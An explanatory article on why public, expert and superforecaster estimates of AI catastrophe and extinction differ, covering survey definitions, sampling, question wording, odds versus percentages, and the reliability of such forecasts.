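# Why public and expert estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and what communication can change

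## What is being estimated, and by whom

Risk perception is the study of how likely people think a harm is, how much it worries them, and what changes their minds. One of its newer subjects is artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the possibility of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers have asked members of the public, people who work on AI, and forecasters with a proven record about this possibility. The groups give different answers, and which group seems most alarmed depends on the question. For example, the public reports more worry about AI than experts do, but gives lower odds that AI will cause a deadly or very costly accident by 2050.

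Arguments over nuclear power did much to start the study of risk perception. Engineers in the 1960s and 1970s calculated that reactors would kill very few people, but much of the public objected to them anyway. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk a society will accept in return for a benefit. A group of psychologists in Oregon, including Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, instead asked people directly to rate hazards, from handguns to food colouring. Experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk also reflected how much dread a hazard aroused and how unfamiliar it was. In later studies, ratings also depended on whether people had good or bad feelings about the hazard. Engineers and the public therefore disagreed partly because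 they were answering different questions.

### The outcomes

A percentage means little without the event attached, and surveys about AI ask about events of very different sizes.

The smallest outcome being estimated is the major harm event. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, defined this as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A single bad train crash would be large enough to qualify. In the same survey, a catastrophe meant the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a little over 8 billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War.

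Forecasters want questions with a clear threshold, even about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled generalists debated threats to humanity for four months in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, the extinction question covered any case in which AI reduces the world's population below 5,000. Estimates differ considerably depending on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of AI extinction by then at 3%.

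In a permanent loss of control, AI systems decide humanity's future and people can't take that power back, but nobody has to die. Surveys often combine this outcome with extinction in a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects AI to take charge and treat people kindly could answer 30% to that question and close to zero to a question about 10% of humanity dying. A disaster could also kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control. Estimates of loss of control and estimates of mass death therefore describe different events and aren't directly comparable.

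The dates and conditions in a question also matter. The tournament asked participants separately about 2030, 2050 and 2100, while the disempowerment question quoted above names no year. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted that question for an audience at Harvard University and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. They note that this instruction may have raised the estimates.

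Most studies summarise a group by its median, the answer that has as many people above it as below. The mean can be much higher when a minority gives high numbers. Kestin and Soares note that the AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the disempowerment question.

### Probability and concern

A probability estimate is a numerical answer to "how likely is this?". Concern is how worried people say they are, usually on a scale of words such as "not at all", "somewhat", "very" and "extremely". It is a mistake to treat concern as a rougher version of the probability.

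Suppose Anna, a primary school teacher, thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. She would not put her children on a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, and this risk threatens everyone she knows, so she ticks "very concerned". Now suppose she had said 20%. She might picture the event in the 2090s, after her own death, or believe that governments will see it coming. She might think that nothing she does could affect it, and have a sick parent to worry about this week. She could then tick "not too concerned" without contradicting herself. Her percentage is only her estimate of how likely the event is, while her level of concern also depends on how bad it would be, how near it feels, whether she can do anything about it, and what else is on her mind.

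People who say they are concerned about AI may have harms other than catastrophe in mind. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center ran surveys in summer and fall 2024 that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made respondents more excited or more concerned, and how much they worried about matters such as job losses, impersonation and inaccurate information. A person can be extremely concerned about all of these without thinking about extinction, so high concern about AI in such a poll is poor evidence of a high estimate of AI catastrophe.

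People's spending priorities can differ from their probability estimates. Hadshar reports that the skilled generalists in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, 4% against 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various threats, they gave AI the largest share. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded relative to the danger. Nuclear weapons came first only when the forecasters had to divide $50 billion and imagine that nobody was yet spending anything, and only in the survey after the tournament.

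Kestin and Soares asked separately about the probability, how confident respondents were in their estimate, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 43% of the 89 people who completed both surveys put the probability below 40%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. More than a third must therefore have held both views.

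### The public, the experts and the superforecasters

"The public" usually means a sample of adults in one country, most often the United States, weighted to match the population. These samples vary in how ordinary their members are. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, the organisers first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people who had left education after high school, and weighted the answers by age, income, party and other traits. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median member of this public spent 29 minutes on each survey, while a typical Pew poll is designed to take ten to fifteen. Weighting can correct for traits such as age and party,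 but not for practised survey-takers being more interested in forecasting than the average citizen.

An expert is anyone a study recruited for knowledge of AI or a related field, and the recruitment rules differ a lot. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues, some of whom may have spent their careers on image recognition without thinking much about catastrophe. The 2022 tournament leaned the other way. Its organisers approached organisations that work on threats to human survival, as well as university departments and company laboratories, and then screened the volunteers for expertise. Murphy and colleagues invited computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, and 339 people took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to catastrophic risks, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of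 respondents. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct both imbalances barely changed the results, though this may not hold for other panels.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency in the early 2010s. Others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They know less about AI than the specialists do, but their estimates merit attention because they are in the habit of estimating carefully. They built their record mainly on political and economic questions whose answers are known soon after the forecast.

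None of these groups has shown that its estimates should be the standard for judging the others. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the scores. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

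Forecasts about 2100 are also hard to reward for accuracy, because nobody can check them for decades. The tournament's organisers asked each forecaster to predict what the other participants would say, and rewarded accurate predictions. Superforecasters did better at this than the specialists, but Hadshar points out that they did so by predicting one another, and they are a small social group whose members have talked about forecasting for years.

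So when public and expert estimates of an AI catastrophe differ, the difference alone does not reveal which side has made the mistake.

### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on whether communication changes these beliefs comes from survey experiments. A computer randomly assigns each participant to see a message or to join a control group, which sees no message or reads something irrelevant. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the messages.

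Suppose that researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to read a statement by AI scientists and another 1,000 to read an article about bird migration. Afterwards 46% of the first group and 40% of the second say that AI extinction should be a global priority. The effect is 46 − 40 = 6 percentage points. Calling this "a 6% increase" would be wrong, because 46% is 15% higher than 40%, though a press release could quote either number. The difference amounts to 60 people, but more than 60 may have changed their minds, for example if 100 moved towards agreement and 40 moved away from it. With groups of this size the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points to 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of only one point, the researchers would need roughly 38,000 people in each group.

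Percentage points can also measure a change in the estimates themselves. If the average answer to "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" is 14% in the message group and 10% in the control group, the effect is 4 percentage points of probability. This does not show what share of people changed their estimates.

The study by Kestin and Soares had no control group, so we cannot tell how much the arguments themselves changed people's estimates. The audience heard a short talk by Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, followed by a moderated conversation and questions, about an hour in all. Attendees answered the same survey before and after. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, with 29 people moving up and 6 moving down. The arguments may well have caused the rise, but answering the same question twice can also shift an answer, as can sitting in a room where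 everyone has just heard that the danger is grave. A second audience, randomly assigned to hear a talk on another subject, would have helped to separate these explanations. Of roughly 180 attendees, 40 answered only the first survey, so their final views are unknown.

Even a well-run experiment can measure beliefs too soon. Researchers often ask their questions minutes after the message, while it is still fresh in participants' minds. Over the following weeks, people forget, hear opposing arguments and return to the sources they trust. Some of the initial shift may not be a change of belief, because participants guess which answers the researchers want and give those answers. Researchers usually check by questioning the same people again a few weeks later, although some will not come back.

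What researchers measure matters as much as when they measure it. A message may change a belief (that a vaccine is safe), an intention (to get vaccinated) or behaviour (turning up at the clinic). Each is harder to change than the one before, because a person may believe the vaccine is safe but never decide to get it, or decide to get it and then forget to book.

COVID-19 is a useful comparison. In early 2020 the disease was new, experts were uncertain and the public was frightened, much as with AI. Within two years researchers had tested many messages in randomised trials. They measured beliefs and intentions, then used vaccination records from clinics and health authorities to check whether people had done what they said they would. Few earlier threats had prompted so many or such varied trials. AI has no equivalent of vaccination records, so experimenters have to use substitutes, such as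 whether a participant signs a petition or writes to a legislator.

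## How far apart public and expert estimates are, and in which direction

Few studies have asked the public, experts and superforecasters the same question, with the same threshold and date. Most of this comparative evidence on AI comes from two studies. The public gave the lowest estimate of the three groups in the 2026 study and the middle estimate in the 2022 study.

### Accidents and extinction

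In the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would drive an event killing at least 50 people, or doing $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in an earlier wave. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the largest group, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks.

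Part of the gap may come from how people add up small yearly chances. Someone who sees about a 4% chance of such an event in any given year should put the chance by the end of 2050 at roughly 63%, counting twenty-four and a half years (1 − 0.96^24.5 ≈ 0.63). The experts' other answers fit that steady rate well. They thought that if the event came at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance of it coming by 2035. The public's 35% works out at a little under 2% a year, so the two groups may be only a couple of percentage points apart about the next twelve months. Practised forecasters are more used to adding up yearly chances than most people are, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether the public didn't do this or thinks such events are rarer.

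The panel's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Both would extend failures that already happen. Extinction has no such precedent, and for that outcome the groups' estimates fall in a different order.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Hadshar reports, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI specialists. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure and two-thirds of the specialists'. The public's figure depends heavily on how the question is asked, since their estimates of extinction fall steeply when researchers ask for odds instead of a percentage. It is also old, as the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.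 For the 2026 wave, the institute's summary gives estimates of an AI catastrophe for experts only, with a median between 2% and 10% by 2100 depending on how fast AI advances.

Superforecasters therefore gave the lowest figure for extinction in 2022 and the highest for a deadly or costly accident in 2026. A generally gloomy or cheerful temperament cannot account for both. Within the tournament, the specialists and the superforecasters moved further apart as the event became less likely:

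- For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the specialists' 12% was about six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.
- For AI extinction by 2100, the ratio was about eight.
- For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.35% and 0.01%, a ratio of 35.
- For AI extinction by 2030, they were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200.

The written arguments from the tournament help explain why extinction divides people more than mass death does. Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that there were many possible mechanisms, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. None of these arguments requires expertise in machine learning, and much of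 the debate concerns logistics and war.

The largest set of expert answers has no comparable set from the public. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since half of the respondents answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who led the survey, the researchers answered several versions of the question, and the median was 5% on all but one, where it was 10%.

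### Concern

The public reports much more concern about AI than most experts do. In its 2024 surveys, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts, whom Pew recruited from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. In both groups, 38% were equally concerned and excited.

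People answer that question by weighing their excitement against their concern, so both affect the answer equally. In the same surveys, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. A medical imaging researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends in disaster, but expects to spend the next decade on tools that catch tumours early, can sincerely answer "more excited than concerned". A warehouse worker who has never considered extinction but expects to lose his job to AI would give the opposite answer.

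The gap between the public and experts narrows or disappears on some harms. Pew found that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses, and 57% and 37% about a loss of human connection. But 55% of each group was that concerned about bias, and experts were, if anything, more concerned than the public about inaccurate information, at 70% against 66%. The public's extra concern is therefore mostly about AI's effects on work and social life.

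The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures, though the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%) had barely changed since March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

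Two other polls that month found similar attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Politico polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

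The Politico question falls between a measure of concern and a probability estimate. "Almost certain" suggests a probability above 90%, but "moderate risk" could mean almost anything. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of humanity being destroyed could reasonably call that a moderate or significant risk. The median respondent chose "moderate", which fits both the public's median estimate of 2% in 2022 and a figure many times higher. If the 17% who chose "almost certain" meant it, their answers alone would bring the public's mean estimate to about 15%, close to the AI researchers' mean in 2023.

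The table sets the main figures side by side, with probability estimates first and polls of concern and perceived risk after them.

| Group | Question | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AI-driven event kills 50 or costs $100 billion by 2050 | May–June 2026 | median 62% |
| Superforecasters | same | May–June 2026 | median 70% |
| US public | same | May–June 2026 | median 35% |
| Tournament's AI specialists | AI extinction by 2100 | 2022 | median 3% |
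| Superforecasters | same | 2022 | median 0.38% |
| Public | same | 2022 | median 2% |
| Published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment; no date | October 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | February 2026 | median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI risk specialists | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | September–November 2025 | mean 21.5% |
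| US public | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2024 | 51% of people |
| AI experts | same | 2024 | 15% of people |
| US public | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% of people |
| US public | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 63% of people |

### Which experts

The expert estimates in the table differ more from one another than most of them differ from the public's. Some of this variation comes from the questions, which cover different events, and much of the rest comes from differences in which experts took part.

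In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who go to such meetups have usually heard the case for AI extinction many times and have often found it persuasive, which may be why they went into the field. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, but it means the 3% reflects the views of specialists in threats to humanity at least as much as those of people who build AI.

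Estimates vary even within this pool. Hadshar reports that the fifth of the AI specialists who best predicted other participants' answers put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the specialists' overall median. That group had only five people, so its figure could easily be a fluke, but the superforecasters who did best also gave lower estimates than their peers, 0.088% against 0.38%.

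People who lead work on AI safety are at the high end of the range. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. These figures include disempowerment as well as extinction, and one attendee put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. Selection effects are strong, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career on it and even less likely to be invited. The survey is therefore a good guide to the views of this community but not to those of AI experts in general.

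*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports a Delphi study of 272 people, held over three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They were invited directly, nominated by a colleague or volunteered through a public form. For each of 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the following five years. Assuming organisations took no new measures, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic". The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities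 such as deception or weapons design.

Those percentages sound far more alarming than anything from the tournament, where the specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. The difference comes mostly from how each study defined "catastrophic". In the Delphi study it meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out this difference, and warn against reading the 18 figures as near-certainty that at least one such event will happen, because the risks overlap and nobody estimated them jointly.

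The lower threshold does not explain the whole difference, though. The panel's harm event in 2026 also included $100 billion in damage, with a much lower bar for deaths. The experts there gave it a 62% chance by 2050, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2031, so very roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure by 2030 for just one of its 24 risks, even though its event required more deaths. A few high answers can inflate an average, and the intangible harms add ways to reach the top level. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only the risks in their own speciality. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even on the assumption that governments and companies take sensible precautions, so some participants may have put a few percentage points on every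 level.

The 2023 researcher survey comes closest to representing the field as a whole. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the full sample, so the headline figure can't be due to worried researchers who had thought about it more.

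This answers the charge of bias, but it raises doubt about how much expertise the 5% reflects. The survey illustrated "very little" thought with "I can't remember thinking about this" and "a little" with "It has come up in conversation a few times". If people who had thought so little about the question gave the same median as the whole sample, then the 5% does not depend on having studied it. It may be a sensible first guess by people who know how AI works, but it is hard to call it expert knowledge of catastrophe. Grace herself says the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, and that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is literal extinction.

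### Whether the figures have a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no group's estimate should be a benchmark, because nobody has a sound method for producing one. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but there is no such set of events for AI extinction. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite how widely estimates varied in the tournament. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates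 of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to tell from zero on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is not enough reason to trust someone's estimates of rare risks, because the record could hide enormous exaggeration. Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and the scores on those events differ only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a standard formula for grading probability forecasts, F's average lead over all events is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001.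 Chance gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For F's lead to stand out, that quantity must fall well below 0.0001, which takes around a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, the other common formula, it takes around a trillion.

They add that the errors probably lean upward, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens, so forecasters have an incentive to raise very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues' tournament findings fit part of this explanation. Participants who were most convinced of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would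 be. The organisers suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views more freely when they don't expect a result that could soon embarrass them.

One good reply to this argument, from Grace, is that policy always rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that speeds up AI development is betting that the danger is small, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also argues that even a rough figure can refute a false claim. A median estimate of 5%, however poorly grounded, disproves the old claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction.

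A reader who commented beneath the essay made a stronger objection, that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about the size of a risk they have just called impossible to estimate. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable principle for making laws, but it has no bearing on whether the true probability is higher or lower than experts think.

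The case for trusting superforecasters over AI specialists when they disagree has weakened. It rested on earlier research in which trained forecasters outdid specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than the superforecasters expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. People who expect slower AI progress will naturally expect less harm from AI by 2100. If the superforecasters expected too little progress, their low estimates of harm are less reassuring, though how much less is unclear.

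Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of events that are common enough to test a forecaster's skill, and they recommend forecasting the economic and social effects of AI. The panel's question about an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is much closer to that kind of forecast than a question about extinction is. By 2050 we will know whether such an event has happened, and the outcome will favor either the public's estimate of 35% or the experts' 62%. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, and the public's median estimate of 2% in 2022 is well within the middle half of the specialists' answers.

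## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

The public's median estimate of a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes from people who mostly had no number in mind until a researcher asked for one. They probably had a vaguer thought, such as "it could happen, but I doubt it". To answer, people have to work out which event the question covers, recall whatever seems relevant to its likelihood, and choose the point on the answer scale that best fits the resulting impression. They can make mistakes at any of these steps, and for very unlikely events, they make many of them at the last step, when they turn the impression into a number.

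### From an impression to a number

Suppose Tom would, if pressed, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. Few people write decimals like that unprompted, and an online slider that moves in whole numbers doesn't allow them. Tom picks 1%, thirty times what he believes, because 0% sounds like "impossible". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) similarly suggests that a count such as "3 in 10,000" may be more useful than a percentage for presenting risks below 1% to the public, because the percentage needs decimals.

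Random error also pushes small numbers upwards. Someone whose settled view is 1% might answer ten points too high because they are tired or have just read an alarming article, but they can't answer more than one point too low. Across a large group, errors near 0% mostly go one way and raise the average, while errors around 50% tend to cancel out. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* discusses this as the end-of-scale effect, the name Baron and colleagues gave it in 2014.

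The scale also affects which answers seem small. This is a form of anchoring, in which a number people can see influences their estimate. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, then put it at about 15%. On a scale from 0 to 100, 15 is close to the bottom, so she may have meant only that the risk was low, but as a forecast it is about forty times the superforecasters' median.

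Specialists in other fields have had the same trouble with bare scales. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uneasy because the line gave them so little guidance, and when they marked several answers on it, they tended to space the marks to look neat. The researchers also asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics and say how many would show another. The experts struggled to imagine that many because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, where the project took place. People estimating the risk of AI catastrophe would find it even harder to picture 100 humanities and count how many AI destroys.

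People who have no idea how likely an event is may answer 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many such answers don't express a probability. The person means "fifty-fifty" in the conversational sense, which can amount to "who knows?". A researcher who takes the answer literally will conclude that the person thinks extinction is as likely as not.

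Answer options in words, like those in the Politico poll, avoid these problems, but researchers can't convert them into probabilities. "Unlikely" could describe both Tom's 0.033% and Khan's 15%, though Khan's estimate is about 450 times Tom's.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who summarised the results with the institute. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The organisers later asked people from the same sample again. This time they showed respondents ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also asked respondents to answer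 by filling in the X in "1 in X".

The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI extinction fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

Karger thinks that people who give a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. That may be right, but the organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A test that separated the two effects would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. Asking the same people twice is also a problem, because someone who has already said 2% may take a list of freak events beside the repeated question as a sign that the researchers thought the first answer too high.

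Later work suggests that the examples do influence answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team cut the rarest events from the list, several respondents gave the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", whatever the number. Karger said he wasn't sure whether such people badly misjudge the risk or are only trying to say that it is very low.

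People also sometimes misread the "1 in X" format, taking 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* therefore advises against comparing risks in this form. An alarmed respondent could have written a huge X by mistake. The medians show no sign that this happened on a large scale, because the median estimate for AI extinction was lower than the one for extinction from any cause, as it should be.

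The second set of answers may not be more considered than the first, even though people had more information when they gave them, because 1 in 30 million is an extremely confident answer. Using recorded deaths from 1970 to 2007, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million. The median respondent therefore rated AI extinction at any time before 2100 as nearly nine times less likely than a given American dying in a terrorist attack in a given year, although there is no comparable record for extinction. It is safest to read both 2% and 1 in 30 million as "very unlikely", which makes the public's 2% weak evidence that the public is more worried about AI extinction than superforecasters are.

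As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter a great deal. If the effect were a thousand times weaker for the AI specialists, their 3% estimate would still fall to 0.005%.

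Replying for the survey of AI researchers in the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace doubts that researchers who answered 5% really meant a much smaller number. She argues that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. The public's answers weaken that argument, because a sample whose median estimate for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% went on to give 1 in 15 million. Her better argument is that if thinking about rare events sharply lowered estimates, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest ones, since they have had more chances to make the comparison. But those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

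### Mean and median

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of AI extinction, and 70 say 1% while 30 say 50%. When the answers are ranked, the middle two are both 1%, so the median is 1%. The mean is (70 × 1 + 30 × 50) / 100 = 15.7%. A newspaper could correctly report either that the typical person puts the risk at 1% or that the average estimate is nearly 16%.

Different mistakes distort the mean and the median. If the 30 people who said 50% meant "no idea" and the researchers leave them out, the mean drops to 1% and the median doesn't change. If instead the 70 who said 1% would have said 1 in 30 million on a different form, the median falls to 1 in 30 million, while the mean only drops from 15.7% to 15%. The public's very large fall in 2022 was in the median, and the mean could have changed much less if even a few people had kept giving high answers.

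The researcher survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% follow much the same pattern as this invented example. The two averages don't show how many of the people who gave high answers had a reason for their number. Grace points out that there are many high answers, and that it would be strange if all of them came from people who were confused and meant to enter a tiny number.

In an earlier survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common single answer was about 1%. Half the sample gave roughly 15% or more, so the answers of 1% were not typical of the whole group. The median was also more than seven times the 2% from the college graduates in 2022, even though both surveys produced percentages. The samples and surveys differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to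 any single difference.

### Naming AI without a prompt

A question that mentions AI extinction prompts people to think about it. To find out how many think of it unprompted, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 to type the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the population.

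When respondents named threats in their own words, about 9% named AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. In 2023 the polling company YouGov had instead given British respondents a list of threats and let them pick up to three, and about 17% picked AI or robots.

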